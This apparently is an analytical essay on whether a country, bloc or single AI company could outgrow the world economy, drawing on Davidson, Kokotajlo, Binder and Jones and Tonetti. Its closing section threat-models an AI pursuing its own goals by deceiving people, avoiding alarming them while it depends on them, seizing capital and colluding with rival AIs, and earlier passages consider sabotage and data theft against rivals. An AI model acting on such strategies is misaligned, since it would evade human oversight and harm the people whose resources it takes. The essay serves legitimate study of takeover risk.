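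AI companies have found it easier to supply their own power than their own chips. Gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, supply Colossus 2, and SpaceX plans to run Terafab on gas generators too, according to Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026). In April the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued SpaceXAI over pollution from the Southaven turbines. Google's parent company agreed in December 2025 to buy Intersect, which develops power plants alongside data centres. Anthropic has pledged to add new power generation and pay for all the grid upgrades its own data centres need, but it is still working out how to apply this to the capacity it leases, which is most of what it uses.

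SpaceXAI builds its own plants, but this has not yet put it ahead. It had the least compute of the five labs in Epoch AI's estimates. It is also renting its first large data centre, Colossus 1, to Anthropic, which owns very little of the hardware it uses.

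## Could one country or trading bloc outgrow the world economy?

A country starts much closer to half of world output than a lab does. The United States, with about a quarter, would only have to triple its output relative to everyone else's, and its government can tax and regulate the power stations and factories that a lab has to rent. Tom Davidson concluded in a Forethought essay that the country leading in AI could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He set aside the possibility of other countries using force to stop the leading country.

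### Why the leader needs half, and preferably more

Davidson's threshold of half of world output depends on hyperbolic growth and on the other countries trading with one another. A country below that threshold would fall behind if it cut itself off, but it could keep trading and bargain with the others one at a time. Davidson doubts that this would work, because a country whose share would shrink towards zero on its own has no leverage to demand a larger share. The obvious deal splits the gains so that everyone's share stays the same, and the United States has not gained a majority of world output after a century of trade.

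If a country or bloc has more than half of the world economy, the size of its majority matters a great deal. In Davidson's example, one economy is 50% larger than another, which puts it 14 years ahead at 3% annual growth. If output later doubles every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, so the larger economy ends up 128 times the size of the smaller. The table repeats this calculation for other starting shares, assuming that the two sides neither trade nor copy each other.

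| Bloc's share of world output when trade stops | Its lead at 3% growth | Eventual share if output doubles every 2 years | Eventual share if output doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.4 years | 62% | 72% |
| 55% | 6.8 years | 91% | 99% |
| 60% | 13.7 years | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 70% | 28.7 years | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The alliance that Davidson has in mind has only a bare majority of world output, so it would need much faster growth to become dominant. He counts 25% for the United States, 15% for the European Union, 4% for Japan, 3% for the United Kingdom, 2% for Canada and 1.5% for Australia, for a total of 50.5%. That puts the bloc about eight months ahead of the rest of the world, and it would lose its majority if Australia left.

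The American figure is also measured at market exchange rates. At purchasing-power parity, which corrects for lower prices in poorer countries, the United States produces about 15% of world output, and the alliance produces well under half. Purchasing-power parity may be the better measure of how many factories and robots an economy can build.

### What Britain's rise shows

Davidson thinks the United States, on its own, could plausibly use AI to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If the United States made a similar gain, with its output growing eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, and it would produce a little over 70% of the total.

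The British figures are uncertain because they come from the economic historian Angus Maddison, whose data before 1870 *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence* describes as containing a large amount of "guesstimation". But only a very large error would change the conclusion. If Britain's true share in 1500 was 2%, its output grew about fourfold relative to the rest, and the same relative growth would still take the United States to about 59% of world output.

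A bigger problem is that Britain's rise took 400 years, which means it grew about half a percentage point a year faster than everyone else. It also never came close to half of world output, because its methods spread to other countries. Maddison's tables, as Silicon Canals quotes them, show Western Europe rising from 23.6% of world output in 1820 to 33.5% in 1913, while the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand went from 1.9% to 21.7%. Together, these countries went from 25.5%, about the share the United States has today, to 55.2% in less than a century. The industrial revolution is therefore a fairly good precedent for a group of countries passing half of world output, but a poor one for a single country, since the United States had overtaken Britain by 1913.

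The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) also examines whether AI will widen the economic gap between countries as industrialization did. It ranks the United States first on most measures of AI investment, performance and use. American companies received $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9 billion in China. But the Council notes that many developing countries have grown faster than the richest ones for the past 25 years, so a leading country would have to reverse that trend to outgrow the rest of the world.

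### Doing without foreign suppliers

No country makes everything it needs, and the chip industry is the clearest example. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. In that case, a country that had 60% of world output would still have 60% of the smaller total.

Recovering from such a fall takes about 1.6 doublings. At 3% growth that is 37 years, which no government would accept. If output doubled every year, it would take 19 months, and if it doubled every week, 11 days. Davidson therefore doesn't think this objection defeats the argument. A leader might also avoid most of the loss by withdrawing from trade gradually, so that its output grew more slowly but never fell. Or it could use the threat of withdrawal to get trade terms that preserved its lead.

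His example assumes that both sides suffer equally. Suppose instead that the leader's output falls to a third and everyone else's to two thirds, because the machines that make advanced chips are abroad. The leader's share then drops from 60% to 43%, which is too small to outgrow the others.

### Why the new machines would appear abroad

Davidson is least sure about diffusion, which helped Japan and later China grow so quickly in the twentieth century.

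He expects a lot of copying because the workers and factories that AI labour needs are mostly outside the United States. In his example, German workers build robots under AI instruction, and both those robots and the ones they go on to build would be in Germany. The output would count towards German GDP, and the German government could tax it, even if an American company took most of the profit. A single AI company could charge monopoly prices, but competition between several might leave most of the gain to the German factories.

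A government could ban such sales, but its own companies profit from them. The rest of the world also learns a little about the technology from each sale, which reduces the selling country's share of future output, and the seller doesn't pay for that loss. To outgrow the world, the government would have to block the sales or charge buyers for the loss as well. Davidson thinks that this would take impressive coordination and that excluding other democracies would offend many Americans.

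Current American policy mostly favors exporting technology over excluding other countries. The Council of Economic Advisers says the administration seeks dominance "through technology exports", and praises Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains that includes Japan and Qatar. Davidson sees two likelier ways that a country might seriously try to exclude others. The United States and its allies could extend their export controls on chips to keep advanced AI from authoritarian countries, or a small group could seize power in the leading country and use obedient AI systems to block any trade that helped others catch up.

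### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo replied in the comments on the essay that even a small country could easily outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps only months, in the intelligence explosion, and if the rest of the world neither attacked it nor imposed a very strong embargo.

Kokotajlo repeated that people copy at human speed, and Davidson replied that foreigners would have AI too. The disagreement then came down to how good that AI would be. Kokotajlo pointed to the *AI 2027* scenario, in which a project six months behind still has AI worse than the best human researchers when the leader's research is running at 100 times normal speed. Davidson accepted that in such a fast takeoff, a six-month lead might mean having a thousand times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times faster. German firms using second-best AI could then be too slow.

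He still thought they might catch up once the leader's software reached its limit, if the leader then needed many years to build up its factories. Kokotajlo expected the industrial build-up to overlap with the software explosion and to be well under way within six months.

Kokotajlo used Israel as an example. Israel produces about 0.5% of world output. To reach half within a six-month lead, it would have to double its output every 24 days, even if the rest of the world didn't grow. The United States would have to double its output only about every four months. Kokotajlo meant output weighted by its usefulness for further growth, which makes the target somewhat easier to reach, since services such as restaurants and haircuts don't help build robots. He also conceded that the United States would probably catch up quickly if it had ten times Israel's compute. Davidson doubted that anyone could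 know whether factories and robots would double in under three months so soon after a software explosion.

Kokotajlo also gave little weight to the robots being on German soil. He said European colonisers had built factories, mines and railways in Africa, America and India, often through trade, without making the local people the winners. Davidson called the comparison chilling. The comparison is a good argument that owning the land under a factory doesn't guarantee a share of the power, but colonisers also relied on armies, which Davidson had left out of his question.

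### Fifty-one against forty-nine

Davidson's fourth objection is that forming a trading bloc would set a precedent for smaller blocs. If 100 people each controlled an equal part of the world economy, any 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. But 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresaw this might prefer that nobody form the first bloc.

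But foresight may not protect the 49. Suppose everyone refuses to join a bloc that might later drop them. A bloc of two equal members is safe because neither has a majority. In a bloc of three, two can drop the third. A bloc of four is safe because dropping one member takes three, and each of those three would refuse, knowing that the other two could drop it next. The same reasoning makes 8, 16, 32 and 64 safe sizes. So 64 of the original 100 could exclude the other 36 and then exclude no one else.

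Real countries aren't equal, and Davidson gives other reasons why a bloc might go ahead. Its members might take the risk, as people who stage coups do, or use AI to make promises they couldn't break. He finds two other reasons more convincing. A shared ideology such as democracy might hold the bloc together, and a single country's government can stop part of its economy from breaking away. Shared ideology fits Davidson's list of allies much better than Pax Silica, whose members have less in common politically.

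### Sunlight that nobody owns

Davidson also describes a route that doesn't depend on a country growing faster than others. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that could collect the rest might in principle increase its output a billionfold, if raw materials allowed. It could use a temporary lead to claim those resources before others were able to.

Claiming energy in space might not increase the leader's share of world output. If a country with 60% of output could claim only 60% of the solar system's energy, its share would stay the same, and other countries would have strong reason to resist its taking more. But claiming energy early could make a temporary share permanent. If a country had 90% of world output because of better technology, and claimed 90% of the available energy before others caught up, the others would still have only 10% of the energy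 after matching its technology.

Davidson doesn't settle whether the first country to arrive could take nearly everything. The law is another difficulty, because he wanted a route that broke no international norms and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming territory in space. Lawyers disagree about the use of resources there. The plan also depends on explosive growth on Earth, because a billionfold increase is about 30 doublings, which would take 700 years at 3% a year.

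Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace objected that even a huge economic lead would not bring "complete world domination", which Bostrom's definition requires. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can dominate neither, because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this. A country far enough ahead might be able to disable those weapons, but that would mean using force, which Davidson's route was meant to avoid.

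### Economists who expect no explosion

Davidson assumes that AI will automate physical as well as mental work and that growth will then keep accelerating. Most economists doubt this, chiefly because an economy needs many kinds of work at once. Even if some tasks become free, output is still limited by the tasks that remain slow, which Jones and Tonetti (2026) call "weak links" in *Past Automation and Future A.I*.

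In their model, making a group of tasks infinitely productive multiplies GDP by:

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ* / (1 − *σ*))

Here *s* is the share of GDP that goes to those tasks, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for *σ*. The last column of the table shows what would happen to the American share of world output if the United States kept the whole gain.

| What AI automates | *σ* | American GDP multiplied by | American share of world output |
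|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 0.5 | 1.02 | 25% |
| All cognitive tasks (a third of GDP) | 0.3 | 1.18 | 28% |
| All cognitive tasks | 0.5 | 1.5 | 33% |
| All cognitive tasks | 0.75 | 3.4 | 53% |
| 95% of all tasks | 0.3 | 3.6 | 55% |

If Jones and Tonetti are right about *σ*, a monopoly on perfect mental labour would leave the United States far short of half of world output, so to reach half it would have to automate nearly all physical work too. But the figures are probably too low, because the formula holds fixed the amount of labour on the remaining tasks. People whose work AI took over could move to those tasks and raise output further.

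Forecasts that assume AI will replace people only in part lead to a similar result. Studies collected by the Council of Economic Advisers estimate that AI will raise GDP by about 1% to 45% over ten years. Even if the United States alone gained 45%, its share of the world economy would rise only to 33%. For AI that could do every human task, the Council cites Hanson's estimate that the economy would grow 45% a year.

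Jones and Tonetti also model growth as AI automates more tasks. If AI follows the pattern of past automation, annual growth in their model reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy comes to behave like the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060, once the last weak links are gone. The paper is marked as preliminary, and they measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over. When they halved that estimate, the minimum gap between machines' and people's yearly rates of improvement fell from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, still concludes that the large gains will come late, because growth speeds up only after AI has automated the vast majority of weak links.

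Coey (*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate, economist Matt Clancy and AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu estimated the chance of explosive growth, which they defined as at least ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade. Assuming that AI could already do most or all human tasks, Clancy put the chance at 10% to 20% and Besiroglu at about 65%.

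Clancy pointed out that electricity and computers transformed American life while growth stayed near 2% a year. He expected "a billion little bottlenecks", such as planning permission, clinical trials, crops that take a season to grow, and customers who prefer a human. Besiroglu replied that earlier machines had each automated a small part of production, whereas AI could take over many tasks at once, and that investors would target the remaining bottlenecks. He thought output could rise ten- to a hundredfold even if humans still did a quarter of tasks. With a *σ* of 0.3, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives only a 1.8-fold rise, or about sevenfold if every displaced worker moved to the remaining tasks.

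Neither side can test its view yet, and both accept that automating everything would cause explosive growth. They disagree about how long the last tasks will take to automate, and a slow acceleration would give followers more time to catch up with a leader. According to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in the fastest scenario that Jones considers, while Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%. If everyone else grew at 3%, the United States would need about 12 years to reach half of world output growing at 13%, and nearly five years growing at 30%. It would have to keep its technology from spreading for that whole time, and no measured lead in AI has lasted much longer than a year.

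Weak links would also make it more expensive for a country to stop trading. Under Jones and Tonetti's assumptions, if a country lost three quarters of its supply of inputs worth just 5% of its GDP, its output would fall by about 29%. Imported chips could easily be such an input.

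## Could one company do it alone?

A company trying to outgrow the world would have to trade at first, because it would own hardly any of the mines, factories and power stations it needed. In an appendix to his Forethought essay, Davidson still called the scenario surprisingly plausible, though unlikely. In his account, the company first wins a monopoly on the best AI, which gives it nearly all of the world's high-quality cognitive labour. It then uses this labour to acquire more physical capital (machines, buildings and infrastructure) than everyone else combined. It has to do this before another company automates AI research and catches up.

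### Holding on to the monopoly

Davidson suggests three ways to keep the monopoly for months or years. One is to buy up most of the world's AI chips. Investors might fund this after seeing what the company's models could do, or its better algorithms might let it earn more from each chip and outbid everyone else. But several of the largest owners of AI chips build their own models, and Google, for one, has little reason to sell. The $131 billion Anthropic had on hand in November is also only about an eighth of what the world may spend on AI chips and data centres in 2027.

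The company could also lobby for rules that suit it. In the comments on the essay, Kokotajlo imagined it proposing that the whole country pool its compute in one project to beat China, with the company's AI running on most of the chips or its managers in charge, which would in effect let it take over its rivals' chips. But the rivals would lobby too, the rule wouldn't bind followers abroad, and the government might want to run the project itself.

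The third way is sabotage, for example through cyberattacks on rivals' research. It would have to work against every serious follower, including government-backed foreign ones. A company that got caught would also give its own government a reason to shut it down. Sabotage can't remove open-weight models that people have already downloaded, though these would matter less if the leader were far ahead.

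### Nine doublings in nine months

Davidson's figure of $400 trillion for the world's productive capital comes from world output of about $100 trillion and four dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output. No company could buy more than half of that, even by spending $1 trillion a year. To own that much, a company would need capital that makes more capital, such as robots and factories that build more robots and factories.

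He generously assumed that the company could acquire $1 trillion of capital and would then have nine months before it lost its lead in AI. If the capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion in that time. The table shows how this total changes with the doubling time.

| Capital doubles every | Capital after nine months | Time to grow from $1 trillion to $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Month | $512 trillion | 8.6 months |
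| 3 months | $8 trillion | 26 months |
| Year | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |

World output is now about $128 trillion, and the same ratio puts the world's capital at about $512 trillion, so nine doublings would only bring the company level with the rest of the world. But one reader pointed out that a company with so much skilled labour might not need half of the world's capital. If its AI made each dollar of capital produce twice as much as anyone else's, the company could match the others' output with half as much capital, which would take one fewer doubling.

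Davidson expected physical capital to double about once a year just after human-level AI, so he would have bet against the company. He used the doubling time at that moment, rather than later when the AI would be much better, because he was thinking about the day the rest of the world also got human-level AI. He reasoned that if the others still had more capital by then, their next doubling would produce more machines than the company had ever built. They would learn more from building them, and would soon have better machines too.

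He then decided that this reasoning should apply later, once the software explosion stops producing gains. Until then, a rival's human-level AI is still far behind the company's. The company would therefore have more time for robot experiments, and more capable AI to run them, before it needed monthly doublings. It might also learn more from each machine it built, and from building in nine successive rounds, compared with one for the rest of the world.

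In the scenario Davidson now finds most plausible, the company has a lead of about six months and $250 billion of capital, which at first takes a month to double. If that capital kept doubling every month, the company would have only $16 trillion after six months. To reach $400 trillion in that time, each doubling would have to take about 13% less time than the one before. In the LessWrong comments on Forethought's essay, Davidson said he would still bet against the company, though less confidently than before.

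### How fast can factories copy themselves?

Today there are about four dollars of capital for every dollar of annual output, so a dollar of capital yields about 25 cents of output a year. If the company reinvested everything and nothing wore out, it would need about 69 cents of output per dollar of capital to double in size every year, or 2.8 times as much. To double every month, it would need about $8.30, or 33 times as much.

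The yearly rate has fairly good support. In 2025 Davidson and his colleague Rose Hadshar described an "industrial explosion", in which AI and robots take over physical work and build more of themselves. They estimated how long a dollar of capital would take to produce a dollar of new value if all of it went into mines, factories and machines.

The physicist Damon Binder tested the idea in much more detail in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (2026). He used American government tables of what each of 398 industries buys from the others, added the equipment each industry needs, and assumed that robots and AI replace all workers. A $30,000 robot could do about $260,000 worth of work a year, so it would pay for itself in about six weeks, and the need to build robots hardly slows growth. The main limit is how quickly heavy industry can make more machinery, metal and buildings.

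After allowing for worse ore, a switch away from fossil fuels and construction delays, Binder found that such an economy could double in nine months to 1.2 years, depending on how hard it ran its plants. If people consumed part of the output, doubling would take 1.2 to 2.2 years. He considers these rates conservative because he assumed no new technology beyond the automation itself. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, he adds ways to go faster with existing methods, such as leaving out everything a factory contains only for its human workers and putting up cheaper, shorter-lived buildings.

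Today's economy couldn't grow that fast straight away. Binder writes in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* that the United States makes too many consumer goods and services, and too little machinery and raw metal. He found that shifting production toward machinery and metal would take several years even on the best path. A company with a nine-month lead would have to avoid most of that delay, probably by buying both from all over the world at once.

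Large factories are an especially slow input. They take at least about six months to build, even in China, and materials go in gradually, so the average dollar is spent about three months before the factory produces anything. If capital doubled every month, it would double three times in those three months, and the company's plants would have to turn out eight times as much new capital as they would if buildings went up instantly.

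Copper is another slow input. People have mined about 800 million tonnes of it so far, and nearly all of that is still in use. Duplicating the world's capital at today's proportions would take another 800 million tonnes, or about 35 years of current production. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses, but the parts would be larger, and making the aluminium would take more smelters and much more electricity.

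One reader of Binder's series thought that advanced chips could become the bottleneck, perhaps after the fourth doubling if not the first, because the industry is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so builders could make up for the long delays by investing more in chip plants. He admitted that he hadn't studied the question in detail. His reply applies better to an economy with years to prepare than to a company in a hurry, because starting more plants doesn't shorten a three-year wait.

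### What production does today

No industry has come close to monthly doubling on a large scale. The table's robot figures come from Denain and Rivière's Epoch AI report, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), and are based on trends from 2022 to 2025. The solar and battery figures are rough and cover 2021 to 2024.

| Product | Yearly production | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
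| Humanoid robots | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Solar panels | 600 gigawatts | About 1.7 years |
| Batteries for electric vehicles | 950 gigawatt-hours | About 2 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |

The humanoid robot industry is growing fastest partly because there are so few of these robots, and most buyers want them for research or publicity. All these industries also bought their steel, machines and labour from a much larger economy. An economy that had to double everything at once couldn't rely on outside supplies like this.

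Sudden demand can speed up production. The fastest case that Denain and Rivière examined was American synthetic rubber in the Second World War, which grew 4.65-fold a year, doubling about every five and a half months. Even with government money, the industry took four years to build. For humanoid robots, the tightest limit is the precision gearboxes in their joints. The world's entire output of these would supply about 500,000 robots a year.

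If a huge demand for robots began at the end of 2027, they think the world could plausibly make 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. At $30,000 each, even 10 million would be worth $300 billion, less than a thousandth of the world's capital. But they assumed ordinary human engineers would be in charge, and mostly left out robots that build robots, so their forecast is little help in predicting what a superintelligent AI could do.

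Kokotajlo thinks such an AI might skip most of this industry. It could use theory to work out how to build tiny self-copying machines, then run only the experiments it needed in thousands of laboratories the company had bought. He put the chance that this could work in under three months between 5% and 50%, and Davidson agreed that it was above 5%. Bacteria can copy themselves in under an hour, so very fast replication is physically possible, but nobody knows how to make bacteria-like machines that build power lines. The monthly rate depends on such an invention, while the yearly rate mostly needs existing technology and full automation.

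Even the yearly rate is uncertain. Moorhouse interviewed Binder in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), and the person who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Binder's analyses showed that an industrial explosion was possible but gave very little evidence of how likely it was. I think that is right, because Binder calculated what a fully automated economy could do if its owners reinvested nearly everything, and they might not.

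### Partners who can wait

The company could go faster by using the plants and skills of existing firms, but those firms might demand a large share of the gains. Davidson's example is the lithography monopolist ASML. If the company offered poor terms, ASML could wait six months and deal with the follower instead.

Kokotajlo answered that the company's AI could steal ASML's data, buy the firm, hire away its staff or pay its suppliers to work for the company. Davidson doubted that theft would work, since such firms already expect it and keep their secrets on offline computers and in people's heads. ASML also built its factories with many years' worth of its suppliers' output, so he thought copying them would take months even for a much more efficient builder. He considered sabotage Kokotajlo's strongest argument, because if the company could hold back all its rivals for years, ASML would have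 no other AI company to wait for.

### What a government can do to one company

Davidson expects a company to be better coordinated than a country, because its managers can turn down a sale that would help others catch up. A publicly listed company has less of this freedom, since its shareholders may object to losing the profit.

But a company has no army, and its plants stand on land that some government controls. Davidson thinks governments would have very strong national-security reasons to intervene, because industry on this scale could also make weapons. On his numbers the company needs only nine months, so how quickly a government acts matters as much as what powers it has.

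Monopoly cases are slow. The US Department of Justice sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, won in August 2024 and got a ruling on remedies in September 2025. Merger law works faster, because American companies must report large purchases in advance and usually wait 30 days, and a judge can block a deal while the case continues. Merger law would do more to stop a company that expanded by buying factories than one that built its own.

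A government can take over a company in a day, but it may not be able to keep it. The US government took control of the railways in December 1917 and ran them until 1920. When President Truman seized the steel mills in April 1952, the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he lacked the authority. A company might also win its plants back in court, but two months would be more than a fifth of its lead.

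A government can impose an export control faster than it can win a lawsuit, because it doesn't have to wait for a trial. In April 2025 the United States told the chip designer Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chips to China. A similar order against an AI company could cut off the foreign sales it needed to pay for its factories. The United States eased the H20 rule in July, however, so the case is better evidence that a government can act quickly against a leading technology firm than that it would keep up the pressure.

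Taxes would not slow the company much. If governments took a fifth of each month's new capital, the company's capital stock would grow 1.8-fold a month instead of doubling. It would reach about $198 trillion after nine months and $400 trillion after a little over ten, about six weeks later than without the tax. That delay would matter only if a follower was close behind. Local decisions might delay the company longer, since Texas has already paused grid connections for data centres and could do the same for factories.

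Davidson thinks one project would have a better chance of outgrowing the world if it had the US government's support and a monopoly on AI within the United States. The government would probably want a large say in return, which would make the project more like a country than a company.

### If the AI system is in charge

In the scenario so far, people run the company and its AI does what they want. An AI system that pursued its own goals would face some different constraints.

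The company wouldn't need many customers. One of Binder's readers asked how an economy could double every month when people can only want so many cars. Another compared it to building automated factories on an alien planet, where the factories can keep multiplying whether or not the native animals want the products. An AI building more factories would have to satisfy only the people who had something it needed. On Binder's figures, reinvesting everything would cut the doubling time from 1.2–2.2 years to 0.75–1.2 years, but a new way of making machines would help much more.

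Staff and shareholders would also have less power to stop the AI. But no country lets an AI own property, so it would have to work through people or companies, or else deceive them. Fines and taxes would matter only while it relied on courts to protect the assets it controlled. Governments could still cut off its electricity or destroy its data centres, and hundreds of trillions of dollars' worth of factories would be very hard to hide.

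Davidson hoped that competition between AI companies might leave much of the gain to firms such as German manufacturers, but competition, too, might protect other people less than he hoped. One reader replied that superintelligent systems would be clever enough to coordinate and keep most of the gain. That is possible, but only if AI systems from rival labs would rather cooperate with one another than earn profits for their owners, and nobody knows whether they would.

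Copper, construction times and the speed of replication would limit an AI as much as a company. An AI could catch up sooner by seizing existing capital. If it took a tenth of the world's $400 trillion, it would need only a little over three doublings to match the rest. But that would be conquest, which Davidson left out of his question. An AI that grew by trade alone would have to avoid alarming people for as long as it needed them to dig ore, run power stations and sell it machines, which could be most of a decade if its capital doubled once a year from $1 trillion.
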